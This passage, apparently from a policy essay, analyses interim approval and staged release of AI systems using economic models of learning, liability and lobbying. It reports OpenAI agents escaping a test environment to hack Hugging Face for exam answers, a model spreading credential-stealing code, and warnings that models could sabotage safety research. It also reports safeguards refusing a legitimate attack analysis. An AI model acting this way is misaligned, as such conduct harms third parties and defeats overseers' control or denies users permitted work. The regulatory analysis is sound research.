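At 30%, waiting for the tests is worth 46, compared with 20 for a full, reversible release that allows learning through use. But if the tests had less than a 58% chance of exposing an unsafe system, the release would be better. So the disagreement between the two papers depends partly on how often laboratory tests catch the harms that use would reveal, which officials could try to measure.

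Gans thinks tests away from the market work well when test conditions match the real world, as they do for medicines and building standards. They work less well when a system changes how people behave. Generative AI might first demotivate students by making their work harder to assess, and later help them by giving each one a personal tutor. A laboratory study would probably find the first effect and miss the second. OpenAI's experience also supports this, since even its improved simulations missed most of the calculator hacking that appeared in live traffic.

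Uncertainty can be a reason to run a small trial as well as a reason to wait. In *Pilot Early, Commit Late*, a 2026 model of firms deciding whether to adopt AI, greater uncertainty about the outcome, with the same average, raises the value of both waiting and running a small pilot but does not change the value of immediate adoption. If the system in the example were worth +200 when safe and about −633 when unsafe, a full release would still lose 50 per period on average, but the 5% trial with an 80% chance of learning would be worth 109.5 instead of 53.5. The paper concludes that the choice between waiting and experimenting depends on how much firms can learn from the pilot.

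### When the firm knows more than the regulator

A regulator often cannot see what a firm is learning. In *Robust Technology Regulation*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2024) study a firm that learns privately as it develops a technology and would always go further than the regulator would on the same evidence. The regulator does not know what the firm will discover, how quickly, or whether it will discover anything. They find that the rule that does best in the worst case is a fixed fee for taking part and a hard limit on how far the firm may go, with no further charge for progress below the limit.

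The rule does not distort the firm's judgement below the limit. If even an overeager firm finds a reason to stop, the regulator would want it to stop too. Once it reaches the limit, the firm has to stop regardless of what it believes.

A tax that rises with progress lacks this protection. Suppose the firm will continue if it thinks the chance of disaster is below 50%, while the regulator would stop at anything above 20%. A long run without accidents might lower the firm's estimate from 49% to 40%, enough for the firm to continue but not enough to satisfy the regulator. Koh and Sanguanmoo call this weak optimism. A tax means the firm needs more good news to continue, but in the worst case it gets just enough at each step, and they show that society's losses can then grow without limit. This is most plausible for rare and extreme harms, such as an engineered pandemic, because there may be no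 small accidents to serve as a warning.

The same two economists combined learning through use with learning through waiting in *Technology Speed Limits*, published in June 2026. In each period the regulator caps the technology at the level it would choose if it controlled the technology directly, given what it knows so far. The firm may stay below the cap without penalty. A firm biased towards speed would do so only if it had learned something worrying or saw value in waiting for news, and its caution benefits society in either case. So whatever the firm learns in private, society does at least as well on average as it would under the regulator's direct control.

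Koh and Sanguanmoo also prove that, among the rules with this guarantee, only the adaptive cap gives the regulator no reason to change course later. This matters because a firm that expects a rule to change may adjust its behaviour to influence the new one.

The guarantee protects against the worst case, so even a firm with excellent private evidence that its product is safe must wait until the regulator has learned enough to raise the cap. A regulator that learned nothing from the firm's progress or the passage of time would have no evidence on which to raise it. The proof also requires that the firm is never more cautious than society and that the regulator can observe and enforce the level. Koh and Sanguanmoo do not say where the first limit should be. With hindsight, they judge that the 2023 open letter calling for a pause on giant AI experiments was premature, because continued scaling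 has taught people a great deal without causing significant harm.

### When nobody can undo a release

A small release can be worthwhile even if it is irreversible. In the two-period example, the 5% trial is worth 53.5 because the regulator can stop the system if it proves unsafe. If the first users instead kept the system whatever happened, but the regulator could still withhold it from everyone else, the trial would be worth about 48, since only 5% of users would suffer the lasting harm.

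If the first release instead makes the system permanently available to everyone, the regulator expects to lose 50 in each period, whatever it learns afterwards. The option to withdraw is then worth nothing, so the regulator makes a single decision based only on whether the expected benefit exceeds the expected harm.

Downloadable models come close to this case. A model's weights are the numbers that determine its behaviour, and a developer that publishes them lets anyone run a copy. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) lists the powers a company has while it hosts a model, such as monitoring use, capping each customer's usage, cutting off abusers, improving the safeguards and shutting the model down. The company has none of these powers over a downloaded copy. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that a host can fix a fault for every user at once, while the developer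 of an open-weight model cannot make anyone install the fix. When OpenAI delayed its open-weight model in July 2025, its chief executive, Sam Altman, gave as one reason that "once weights are out, they can't be pulled back", Gizmodo reported.

Developers can still release a model in stages before the irreversible step of publishing its weights. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) describes options ranging from hosted access, through researcher-only access, to fully public weights, and *Beyond the Binary* (2026) would make how far a developer may go depend on demonstrated safety. A regulator can reverse the hosted stage, and perhaps the research stage if nobody leaks the weights, but publication still has to pass the one-off test.

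Evidence from hosted use is also a poor guide to how a model will behave once people can download it, because they can retrain it and remove its safeguards. Testers therefore need to try removing the safeguards before publication. Marking the weights so that others can identify copies may help investigators afterwards, but the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* notes that people can defeat such marks with some effort.

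Open-weight developers reasonably reply that refusing publication achieves little if an equally capable model is already available. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) argues for measuring the effect of withholding as the delay it causes each kind of user. A group that can use a substitute suffers no delay. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* put the leading closed models less than a year ahead of the best open ones. This gap limits both the harm that a refusal can prevent and the benefit that people lose while they wait. A regulator applying the test should therefore count only the benefits and harms that the new model adds.

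Restrictions can also burden defenders more than attackers. According to BTPM's *Why did OpenAI's and Anthropic's AI models hack other companies?* (2026), Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and software, tried to use Anthropic's models to analyse an attack on its systems in July 2026. The models' safeguards blocked the analysis because they treated studying an attack like launching one, so Hugging Face turned to a model from the Chinese firm Z.ai.

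Theft can turn a capped release into an uncapped one. Suppose thieves might take the model during the trial, leaving everyone with access in the second period. Each 10-percentage-point increase in the probability of this lowers the value of the 5% trial by 10.6. At a probability of 20%, the trial is worth about 32. If the probability is slightly above 50%, refusal is better, provided that it also prevents the theft. It might not, since thieves can also take an unreleased model.

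Some harms also continue after the regulator has ended access. BTPM reported that during one of Anthropic's security tests, a model uploaded malicious code to a public registry of Python software. A security company downloaded the code, which then stole some of the company's credentials. Switching off a model does not remove code that it has already spread. If lasting effects like these made an unsafe system ten times as harmful in the first period, the loss from the 5% trial would rise from 2.5 to 56.5, slightly more than the 56 it could gain. Where harm can spread in this way, the regulator has to limit what the system can reach as well as how many people can use it.

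### Risks before any release

Rules about release do not necessarily cover development. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) reports that frontier companies use their most advanced models internally for weeks or months before a possible public release. By June 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of Anthropic's internal code, according to Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why*. Transformer also warned that a malicious employee could misuse an unrestricted internal model, and that a capable model could quietly sabotage the research used to build its successors.

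The attack on Hugging Face came from a test of this kind. OpenAI's agents were taking a hacking exam when they escaped from their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, because they had worked out that the answers were there. One of the models was a version of GPT-5.6 without its usual safeguards. The other was a more capable prototype that OpenAI (2026) said it had never intended to release, so a regulator that approves only releases would never have considered it.

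OpenAI later acknowledged that earlier signals could have prompted a faster response, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Tom's Guide's *AI agents are going rogue* reported that Google, Meta and Anthropic had also acknowledged that their models entered real systems without permission during research or testing. All three blamed test environments mistakenly left connected to the internet.

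*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) traces the problem to ordinary product law, which assumes that development ends before use begins and that danger comes from customers' use. Newer rules in California and New York, and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, ask developers to plan for the risks of internal use and report on them. California also requires quarterly summaries, as *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) explains. But these reporting duties do not require developers to get permission. Lawyers disagree about whether the EU's AI Act covers accidents in testing, according to Constantin (2026) in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. In early December the European Commission was still assessing OpenAI's and Anthropic's replies to its questions, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI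 and Anthropic replies as probes loom*.

A regulator could make approval depend on a firm's conduct before release. For example, it could refuse interim approval to a firm whose test environments had failed until an outside inspector had checked the repairs. This would give firms a commercial reason to test carefully. But the regulator would have no leverage over a developer that does not want to sell anything, and it could act only after an accident.

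A more direct answer is to start the stages earlier. Koh and Sanguanmoo's limits can apply to development as well as release, because the "level" in their models can be the computing power used to train an AI system. A firm would then need permission to train a system with more than a set amount of computing power, and the regulator would raise the limit as evidence came in.

Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, analyses several rules of this kind, most of them proposed by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. They include:

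- a pause on improving frontier models;
- minimum shares of computing power for customers and for safety research;
- a rule that companies may use only models at least nine months old for AI research;
- a ceiling on each company's risk of causing a catastrophe, such as 1% a month, as judged by outside assessors.

Gan separates the danger of operating a model, which builds up each month, from the danger of advancing to a stronger one, which depends on how far the developer goes. Slowing down spreads the same advance over more months, so it increases the danger from operation without reducing the danger from advancing. While it lasts, a pause stops the danger from advancing, but the company's existing models remain dangerous. Delay therefore helps only if people use the time for research that makes later models safer, and nobody knows how productive that research is.

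Without protection, the strongest model in Gan's scenario would be about 57 times as dangerous as the ceiling allows. Closing that gap takes about 17 months, even if all computing power goes to safety research. The regulator also promises to delay development by at most a year, so that a rival does not catch up. No policy can meet both the ceiling and the limit on delay if safety research is less than 57% as productive as the scenario assumes.

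Gan shows that a developer could keep both if research were somewhat more productive than that minimum. It would first devote all its computing power to safety, then repeat its original development plan. By then it would own more chips, so the plan would use a smaller share of them and leave the rest for safety and customers. Under one version of this policy, the risk of catastrophe is 8%, compared with 75% at full speed, and customers lose 13% of the value of five years of AI services. These figures rest on the AI Futures Project's judgements rather than measurements, so they are more useful for comparing rules than for predicting danger.

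Gan's distinction also reveals a drawback of waiting at the point of release. While officials study a model, the company may go on using it and training the next one. The *Internal Deployment Gaps* paper points out that the public and lawmakers can see signals from outside use but not from internal use. A long delay can therefore leave part of the risk in place and reduce what the regulator learns about it. To avoid this, a regulator that holds a model back needs to know what the company is doing with it in the meantime. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* proposes that companies report such models' capabilities, uses, safeguards and governance.

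## How should the conditions of an interim approval be set?

The payment software in the opening example had permission to serve 5,000 customers of one bank for a year, provided the firm reported every mistaken transfer and proved its case by the tenth month. A regulator has to choose each of these terms and settle in advance what should stop the software early, what happens if the year ends without a decision, and whether the firm may update the software in the meantime.

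### How much evidence each decision needs

Henry, Loseto and Ottaviani (2018), in *Regulation with Experimentation*, study a product that goes through two phases. Before release, the firm pays for tests and nobody is at risk. After release, evidence arrives without a testing bill, perhaps at a different speed, but an unsafe product harms people in the meantime. Everyone sees the same evidence and uses it to update the probability that the product is safe. The best policy has three thresholds:

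- The firm should give up testing if the probability falls low enough.
- The regulator should approve the product if the probability rises high enough.
- After approval, the regulator should revoke if the probability falls to a level between those two.

A regulator may have good reason to withhold approval from a product that is 60% likely to be safe, but not to revoke approval if the product already has it. Before approval, more tests can reduce the doubt without hurting anyone. After approval, the product is producing benefits and evidence, and the model treats revocation as final.

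The revocation threshold follows from the model's equations. Let *B* be the yearly benefit if the product is safe, *H* the yearly harm if it is unsafe, and *r* the rate at which society discounts the future. Let *g* be the speed of learning, measured as the average yearly movement of the log-odds towards the truth. The regulator should revoke when the odds that the product is safe fall to

(*H*/*B*) × (λ − 1)/λ, where λ = ½[1 + √(1 + 4*r*/*g*)]

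Suppose *B* is 100 and *H* is 400, as in the earlier examples. If the regulator learns almost nothing from use, the second factor is close to 1, and it should revoke the approval once the chance that the product is unsafe passes 20%. With a discount rate of 10%, the limit rises to 33% if learning is slow (*g* = 0.05) and to 63% if it is ten times as fast. The regulator can tolerate more doubt when use is informative, because it will find out sooner whether the product is safe, and a safe product would bring benefits for years. The higher limits apply only if the regulator will actually revoke the approval and the harm then stops. If either is doubtful, the limit should be closer to 20%.

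### What the firm reports and what triggers a pause

Officials need triggers for revoking approval that they can count, such as the number of mistakes. Suppose that a safe version of the payment software makes an average of one mistake in 10,000 transfers and an unsafe version makes five. The regulator starts with a 30% chance that the software is unsafe and revokes approval if that chance reaches about 60%. Each mistake multiplies the odds that the software is unsafe by five, while every 10,000 transfers divides them by about 55. After 10,000 transfers, three mistakes put the chance at 50% and a fourth raises it to 83%, so the regulator revokes approval at four mistakes. After 20,000 transfers, the limit is six mistakes in total.

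A permit that stopped the software at its first mistake would stop a safe version almost two-thirds of the time within 10,000 transfers. If the limit were the fourth mistake, the regulator would stop a safe version about 2% of the time and an unsafe one nearly three-quarters of the time.

The firm therefore has to report the number of transfers as well as the number of mistakes. It should also say which customers and set-ups they came from, since mistakes that share a cause are not independent. *AI Deployment Authorisation* (Saparning, 2026), an untested proposal for digital permits, suggests storing a cryptographic fingerprint of the evidence behind each decision so that later changes to the evidence can be detected.

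A pause does less harm than revocation because the regulator can lift it, so it can have a lower trigger. One serious incident may be enough, even if it barely changes the estimated overall risk. In 2024, for example, the US aviation regulator grounded Boeing's 737-9 MAX aircraft until they could be inspected. Saparning would also allow suspension when a system's behaviour drifts or the law changes.

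Firms do not always deliver the studies they promise. Carpenter and Ezell cite a review of drugs approved in the United States in 2008, which found that five years later firms had fulfilled only 26 of 85 commitments to do follow-up studies. Since 2023, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has had the power to require that a confirmatory trial begin before it grants an interim approval. An AI regulator could copy this by allowing no users until the firm's logging and measurement are working.

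### Where liability helps and where it gets in the way

Henry and colleagues also ask whether a regulator that can approve products and revoke approval still needs liability. In their model, an unregulated firm would release its product at once and never withdraw it, because it earns the same whether the product is safe or not. The best mix of rules depends on how much of a safe product's benefit goes to people other than the firm.

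Suppose a safe product is worth 100 per period to society, of which the firm earns 50, and an unsafe one costs society 400 while the firm still earns 50. Damages of 450 would make the firm lose as much as society when the product is unsafe, but the firm would gain only half as much when it is safe, so it would withdraw the product too early. Damages of 250 would leave the firm with 50 if the product is safe and −200 if it is unsafe, half of society's stakes in both cases, so it would withdraw the product at the right moment. But the firm would still pay the full cost of testing, so it would test too little, abandoning some good products and releasing others on too little evidence.

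If the regulator orders revocation instead, the firm pays no damages and is more willing to test. When testing is cheap, though, it releases its product on weaker evidence than it would under liability. A separate approval decision prevents this. The model then gives three cases:

- If the firm earns the whole benefit of a safe product, full liability is enough, and the powers to approve and revoke are redundant.
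- If others receive a modest share, the regulator should approve and revoke at the ideal thresholds and add some liability. Otherwise the firm would keep testing poor products in the hope of approval, since it would not pay for their harm.
- If others receive a large share, liability is redundant, because the main danger is that the firm will not test at all. The regulator should then promise standards slightly below the ideal.

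These results assume that the firm can pay damages, shares the regulator's beliefs and cannot hide results. Guerreiro and colleagues found that liability does much worse without the first two assumptions. Henry and colleagues also leave out the risk of regulatory capture.

They think real regulators behave as the model recommends, and cite aircraft as an example of lenient approval. One manufacturer approved 90% of the design decisions for its own aircraft, and the 737 MAX took only 394 days from first flight to certification. But 737 MAX planes later crashed in Indonesia and Ethiopia, so common practice is poor evidence that this much leniency is right. The model also supports leniency only where firms would otherwise test too little, and public subsidies for testing would reduce the need for it.

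### Who may use the product, and for what

Guerreiro and colleagues base the number of users on what the regulator expects to learn from them. *Conditional and Lenient Drug Approvals* (Xu, Lopomo and colleagues, 2025) gives a different reason for admitting people early: their purchases help pay for the confirmatory test.

In their model, a drug has passed small trials, and a large one would show how well it works. Only the firm knows what the large trial would cost. The regulator cannot pay the firm to run it, but it can offer two other incentives. It can grant interim approval for a share of patients, and it can be lenient, promising in advance to convert the interim approval to full approval on a result it would otherwise reject.

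If the firm would profit from the trial even at the highest plausible cost, the regulator should offer no leniency. It should admit all patients early if the drug already looks promising and none if it does not. If the cost might put the firm off, the best policy is usually close to a single take-it-or-leave-it offer. The firm runs the trial if

trial cost < interim profit + later profit × chance of conversion

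Interim sales also raise later profit, because doctors and patients get to know the drug.

Xu and colleagues apply their model to a cancer drug, avelumab. In one case, the drug is expected to lose society about $15 a dose at its initial price, and the trial could cost anywhere from $98 million to $631 million. Without interim approval or leniency, the model gives the firm an expected profit of about $440 million before trial costs, so the firm runs the trial only if it costs less than that. There is a 64% chance that it does, and the expected gain to society is $187 million. With interim approval for about 43% of patients, even a firm facing the highest trial cost would run the trial. Early sales would lose society about $29 million, but society's total expected gain would rise to $270 million. Leniency alone would raise the gain to $231 million. Adding leniency to interim approval would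 bring no further gain for this drug, though leniency matters more for drugs with worse prospects.

Multiplying the extra $83 million by the 79 drugs that received interim approval in the United States from 2015 to 2024 gives more than $6 billion. This figure is rough because it treats every drug as similar to avelumab, and because the range of trial costs comes from 13 other drugs, with the highest cost particularly uncertain.

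Several things would have to be true for the result to apply to AI:

- *Testing is expensive enough to put firms off.* This may be true of a small company making a medical tool. A large developer that has already spent heavily on training a model is unlikely to abandon it because of the cost of a trial. The model then recommends no leniency.
- *The dangers are known and the benefits uncertain.* Small trials usually reveal a drug's toxicity, and the large trial measures how well it works. With general-purpose AI, the usefulness is often obvious and the harm is not, so a lenient promise could commit the regulator to accepting an unknown danger.
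- *The regulator can keep its promises and revoke.* If it cannot revoke, the firm gets its interim sales whether or not it completes the test.
- *The later market is worth waiting for.* In the calibration, the interim period covers four of the drug's 17 years of sales at the full price. If a firm replaces an AI model after 18 months, a one-year interim period covers most of its life, and the firm loses little by failing to earn conversion.

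Xu and colleagues also assume that the regulator learns nothing from ordinary use of a drug, because the people who choose it are not typical patients. For AI, learning from use is a main reason to grant interim approval, so in this respect their model understates the value of such approval.

Limiting who can use a product under interim approval can produce more evidence about how it performs. When an Alzheimer's drug received interim approval, Medicare, the US public insurer for older people, paid for it only if patients agreed to join a study of its effects. An AI regulator could likewise limit a system to customers who agree to share records of what it did. It can also limit the system's uses, for example by allowing the payment software to prepare large transfers but requiring a clerk to send them.

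### When caution comes from fear of blame

Officials may limit access even when they expect to learn nothing. In Malladi (2020), *Judged in Hindsight*, a regulator knows the best and worst possible outcomes but not their probabilities. The truth will eventually come out whatever the regulator does, and critics will then compare its decision with the best one. To minimise the worst criticism it could face, it should approve

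best gain / (best gain + worst loss)

of the market. If the product is worth either +100 or −400, this is 100/500, or 20%. At that level the regulator's worst mistake costs 80 either way. It could achieve the same result by making everyone wait for the first 80% of the product's useful life.

This is usually bad for the public. If the product had a 10% chance of being unsafe, releasing it to everyone would be worth 50 per period on average, compared with 10 for releasing it to 20% of users. If the chance were 30%, the partial release would lose 10 per period on average, while refusing approval would lose nothing. If critics counted harm twice as heavily, the approved share would fall to 11%, even though the product was the same.

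Malladi cites a former FDA scientist, Henry Miller, whose team was ready to recommend a new insulin after four months. A supervisor objected that if anything went wrong later, people would say the agency had rushed. Drug reviews have taken between a week and 82 months after firms had submitted all their evidence, although the agency eventually approved nearly all the drugs that reached that stage. Stern (2016), in *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty*, found that the first medical device of its kind spent 34% (7.2 months) longer in approval than later ones. That fits Malladi's explanation, but reviewers of a first device also have no earlier case to show what evidence to ask for. Earlier studies of drugs, however, had found that pioneers had an advantage.

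Outsiders can't tell whether officials imposed a cap or a delay out of fear or as part of a plan to learn. One safeguard is to require officials to publish what they expect to learn and by what date.

### How long the approval lasts, and what happens when it ends

The interim period has to be long enough to produce the evidence needed for full approval. Under the rule of three, showing that the harm rate is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 independent uses without harm. If 5,000 customers each make one transfer a week, that takes six weeks. Clerks might take a year or more to lose the skill of spotting a wrong transfer, so a regulator that cares about this needs a longer permit or a separate study.

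When an interim approval period ends, who bears the burden of proof matters most. A 1938 US law gave the FDA only 60 days to reject an unsafe new drug. After the sedative thalidomide caused birth defects, Congress extended this to 180 days in 1962 and required firms to prove that their drugs worked. An interim approval can likewise either lapse unless the firm proves its case, or continue unless the regulator proves harm.

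If approval continues by default, a firm that expects bad results has a reason to delay them. Suppose that firms with safe products miss the deadline 10% of the time and firms with unsafe products 50% of the time. If the initial chance that a product is unsafe was 30%, a missed deadline raises it to 68%. In the running example, a second trial with 5% of users would still be worth 13.6 if it had an 80% chance of revealing the truth. If the firm's record suggests only a 20% chance, the trial would lose 5.6, and the regulator should let the approval lapse.

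If an interim approval lapses by default, officials can take a good product off the market by doing nothing. A reasonable compromise is for the approval to lapse if the firm misses its deadline, but to continue for a fixed time if the firm has met its deadline and the regulator is late. This gives both sides a reason to act on time, although firms can use the interim period to lobby for a favourable decision.

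Henry and colleagues' thresholds suggest that the regulator can also renew a permit at its current size and ask for more data when the evidence justifies neither expansion nor revocation. Extending the product to everyone should require as much evidence as a new approval, while existing users should lose it only if the probability of safety falls to the revocation threshold.

### Whether an update needs a new approval

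A drug's molecule stays the same during a trial, but a developer may change an AI model every few weeks. Carpenter and Ezell point out that further training or new software around a model can alter its risks, and that nobody has settled when a modified model becomes a new product. Such changes also affect the evidence, because regulators can pool reports only if they concern essentially the same thing.

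Suppose a product is used 3,000 times a month without harm and changes every month. If each change restarts the count, the regulator can never rule out harm rates below about 1 in 1,000. If it pools a year's results, it can rule out rates down to about 1 in 12,000, but only by assuming that the changes did not affect the harm rate. Restarting the count would prevent firms that fix faults quickly from ever converting their interim approval, while pooling would allow a firm to earn approval with one model and sell another.

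A regulator could instead base its decision on measured behaviour. The firm would rerun an agreed set of tests after each change and could keep relying on its existing evidence if the results stayed within an agreed range. A new ability, such as sending money without a clerk, would need a new approval whatever the test results. Williams and colleagues found that a model's behaviour can change during its lifetime, so its name or version number is a poor guide to how it behaves.

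### Can a regulator enforce such conditions on AI?

Carpenter and Ezell (2024) doubted that approval regulation could yet work for the most advanced AI. Such regulation depends on conditions that drug regulators now take for granted but that took most of a century to develop.

Regulators need to measure the risk, which is harder for AI than for drugs because nobody can list all the possible harms. Carpenter and Ezell compare tests in which experts try to make a model misbehave with financial regulators' stress tests, which before the 2008 crisis did not include a severe enough fall in house prices. The newer methods of Williams, Li and their colleagues help with fairly common failures, such as the payment software's mistakes, but not with rare catastrophes.

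Regulators also need to see what firms are doing. Drug trials involve hospitals, ethics boards and public registration, and US agencies employ more than 60,000 people to examine banks. But AI developers can test and use models in-house, including models they never plan to release. Large training runs are easier to detect because they need a lot of computing power. A company that builds a product on someone else's model may know too little about it to test it properly.

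Finally, a veto works only if firms obey it. Drug companies have a strong reason to obey, because they will need the same agency to approve their future products. Large AI developers have the same reason, because they release models often. This reason is weaker for small firms that modify an existing model, developers in other countries and people who steal a model's weights.

*Certified Safe* (2024) proposes a detailed scheme that addresses some of these doubts. It is based on how the US Federal Aviation Administration certifies aircraft and has a series of gates that begins before a model exists. A developer planning to train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations would apply to a new federal agency for permission. The application would describe the model, the training schedule, the security of the data centres, and safety measures strong enough for a model somewhat more capable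 than expected.

The developer would forecast how the model will perform at several checkpoints during training, with a range of error for each. If it forecasts a score of 40% to 50% on a hacking test halfway through and the model scores 65%, the developer has shown that it does not understand its model well, and the agency could order a pause. A developer that forecasts too high would have to pay for unnecessary protection. While training continues, the agency and the developer would agree on a list of requirements for release and a test for each. After release, the agency could recall the model.

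The checkpoints make development easier to observe and replace some of the uncertainty about risk with forecasts that officials can check. But a test score does not give the probability of harm, and *Certified Safe* acknowledges that the forecasting methods may miss abilities that appear suddenly. The unsolved problems it lists also include secret internal use, the difficulty of writing a complete list of requirements, and the lack of reliable tests.

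The computing threshold may also become outdated. *Certified Safe* notes that in late 2023 a model with 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) outperformed the best model of 2021, which had 280 billion. If developers keep getting better performance from less computing, dangerous models could fall below the threshold.

According to both works, regulators will learn as they go. Carpenter and Ezell note that the US drug law of 1906 let the government remove products from sale but not block them beforehand. *Certified Safe* suggests that AI approval could start at release and extend to training later. Carpenter and Ezell acknowledge that a severe harm might come before the regulator has learned enough to prevent it.

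For now, approval is easier to enforce on a particular use than on a general-purpose model. The payment software is an identifiable product. A bank can count its mistakes, an inspector can read its records and the customer can switch it off. But approving uses one at a time leaves the underlying model unexamined, and a dangerous ability in that model could affect every product built on it.

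## How do firms use the interim period to influence the final decision?

During an interim approval, a product can become entrenched, meaning that it gains users, revenue and political support that make it hard to withdraw. Before a product goes on sale, a refusal disappoints the firm that made it and a few investors. A year into an interim approval, many more people would mind losing it. The payment software from the earlier examples now has 5,000 customers, a sales team and a bank that has moved its clerks to other work, and other companies may have built products on top of it. All these groups acquired their stake while the regulator was still finding out whether the software was safe.

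The people who would gain from revocation are harder to organise. A customer who lost money to a mistaken transfer may blame the bank rather than the software, and people the software will harm next year don't know it yet.

### A race between regulators and industry

Callander (2025), in *Regulating AI*, describes the regulation of a new technology as a race. For an old, stable technology, a government can set good rules before the industry becomes powerful. With AI, nobody yet knows what the good rules are, and policymakers find out mainly by watching people use it. But as use grows, the industry also gains the political strength to block the rules policymakers want.

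Callander builds on Gans's model of learning through use, which treats a release as either reversible or irreversible from the start. In Callander's model, reversibility instead declines as the industry grows, so a regulator might learn what it needed to know but no longer be able to act on it.

In Callander's account, an industry's political power depends on how many votes it can deliver, directly or indirectly. That in turn depends on:

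- how many people work in the industry and its supply chain;
- how sympathetic the public is to it;
- how much money it has;
- where its supporters live, given the electoral system.

A firm can therefore be rich and politically weak, or the reverse. This matters when a regulator chooses the first users, because 5,000 small businesses spread across every electoral district could be a much stronger lobby than 5,000 customers of one bank, even though both groups fill the same quota.

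Callander's argument is not a tested model. His main example is the cryptocurrency industry, which he describes as the largest political contributor in the 2024 US elections. The example shows how quickly a young industry can turn market value into political contributions, but crypto firms did not gain that position under staged approval.

### What losing control costs

The 5% trial in the earlier example was worth 53.5 if the regulator always acted on what it learned. Always expanding a system that the trial had shown to be unsafe would cost 96 on average (24% × 400), and always expanding after an inconclusive trial would cost another 10 (20% × 50). If *q* is the probability that the regulator wants to stop the expansion and fails, the interim approval is worth

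53.5 − 96*q* − 10*q* = 53.5 − 106*q*

This reaches zero when *q* is 53.5/106, or about 50%. Above that, the regulator should refuse at the start. A full release in the first period, which was worth 6 with perfect control, is much more fragile:

| Chance that the regulator fails to stop expansion | 5% trial | Full release in the first period |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 53.5 | 6 |
| 10% | 42.9 | −4.6 |
| 25% | 27 | −20.5 |
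| 50% | 0.5 | −47 |
| 75% | −26 | −73.5 |

The table uses the same *q* for both, but a larger release probably creates more defenders. Suppose a trial with 20% of users had a 95% chance of revealing the truth. With perfect control it would be worth 56.5, slightly more than the 5% trial. If the extra users raised *q* from zero to 3%, the larger trial would be worth 53 and the regulator should prefer the smaller one. Guerreiro and colleagues' formula for the best cap ignores politics, so the cap it gives will be too high wherever users become defenders.

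*q* may also depend on the evidence. A regulator can publicly justify withdrawing a popular product more easily with proof of serious harm than with only a suspicion after an inconclusive trial. If *q* were 10% after proof of harm and 80% after an inconclusive trial, the approval would be worth 53.5 − 9.6 − 8 = 35.9.

A firm can gain from expansion even when the trial has shown that its system is unsafe. Suppose a full release earns the firm $50 million per period whether or not the system is safe. Raising the chance of expansion by 10 percentage points is then worth $5 million to the firm and costs society $40 million, or 40 cents per person if the harm falls evenly on 100 million people. Callander draws on the economist Mancur Olson, who argued that the weight of organised groups predicts policy better than opinion polls do.

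Rent-seeking is spending effort to gain an advantage from government rather than by making a better or safer product. During an interim period, its most direct form is lobbying to convert the interim approval into a full one. The firm can stress how many people depend on the product and ask customers to say so themselves. Revocation would harm those people, and a regulator should take that into account. But a regulator that considers this harm only when making the final decision rewards firms for creating dependence, so it should estimate the harm from withdrawal before granting the interim approval.

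### Delaying the evidence

A firm that already has customers may not want a final decision. Let *s* be the share of the full market that the interim approval gives the firm, and *p* the firm's own estimate of the chance that its confirmatory evidence will be good. Assume that profit grows in proportion to users, that bad evidence ends all sales, and that nothing happens to a firm that is late. Submitting the evidence now gives the firm, on average, a share *p* of the full market in the next period. Waiting gives it *s*. The firm gains by waiting if

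*s* > *p*

With a 5% cap, only a firm that gives itself less than a 5% chance of success would stall, whereas with a 40% cap, a firm with a 30% chance would stall too. A small cap therefore gives firms more reason to finish their studies, and it also limits the number of people exposed.

Firms can also shape the evidence, for instance by running a trial at several sites and reporting only the best site's results. This can remove most of the trial's value, as the earlier example showed. Firms that choose their own early users can more subtly pick careful, well-staffed organisations that are likely to do well with the product.

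### Not looking for harms

A firm can avoid the risk of concealing a bad result by never running the study. *Regulation and responsible innovation* (Figueroa, Guadalupi and Lemus, 2026) models a firm that divides a fixed budget between developing a product and investigating whether it is harmful. Spending more on investigation lowers the chance of finishing the product. The regulator can act only once the product is on the market. It can then investigate and fine the firm if it finds harm, or try to ban the product without proof of harm, though the ban may fail for political or legal reasons.

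A simplified version shows how this works. Suppose that the chance of finishing the product equals the share of the budget spent on development, and the chance of discovering whether it is safe equals the share spent on investigation, *x*. The regulator does no research of its own and bans anything known to be unsafe, which is a 30% possibility. A product on the market earns the firm 50, so a product whose safety the firm has investigated is worth 0.7 × 50 = 35 on average. Let *u* be the chance that a product stays on sale when nobody knows whether it is safe. The firm's expected profit is

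(1 − *x*) × [35*x* + 50*u*(1 − *x*)]

The firm does best by spending half its budget on investigation if unexamined products never stay on sale, 30% if they stay on sale 20% of the time, and nothing if they stay on sale 35% of the time or more. So a firm that expects to keep an unexamined product on the market about a third of the time, perhaps because it has good lobbyists, has no financial reason to look for harm.

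Figueroa and colleagues find, more generally, that firms do not investigate their products under any mix of fines, investigation budgets and powers to ban that makes the regulator decide correctly after release. If the expected harm is moderate, the regulator leaves unexamined products on sale, so a firm that discovers harm gains nothing and may be fined. If the expected harm is large, the regulator bans unexamined products, but it also takes the whole profit in fines from any product it allows after learning of the harm. To get firms to investigate, a government has to accept some worse decisions later, such as letting firms keep part of the profit when they disclose a tolerable harm, or banning unexamined products that are probably fine.

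Two assumptions limit how far this applies to AI. Figueroa and colleagues consider products that a firm cannot easily modify after finding a problem, whereas AI developers can often fix a fault and so benefit more from finding it. They also assume that whatever the firm discovers becomes public. A firm that can keep its findings private has more reason to investigate but may show the regulator only the favourable ones.

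In their model, when the winner takes the whole market, each firm investigates less than a monopolist would because it fears falling behind. But the chance that at least one firm discovers the harm may still rise, because several are looking. This is more likely when luck largely decides who wins, since a firm then gives up less by being careful. Figueroa and colleagues point out that OpenAI promised 20% of its computing resources to a team working on long-term risks, then disbanded it. They also cite a finding that nearly 90% of AI companies do no research on responsible AI. Both fit the theory, but neither shows that regulation caused the firms' behaviour.

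### Burdening rivals and choosing who gets access

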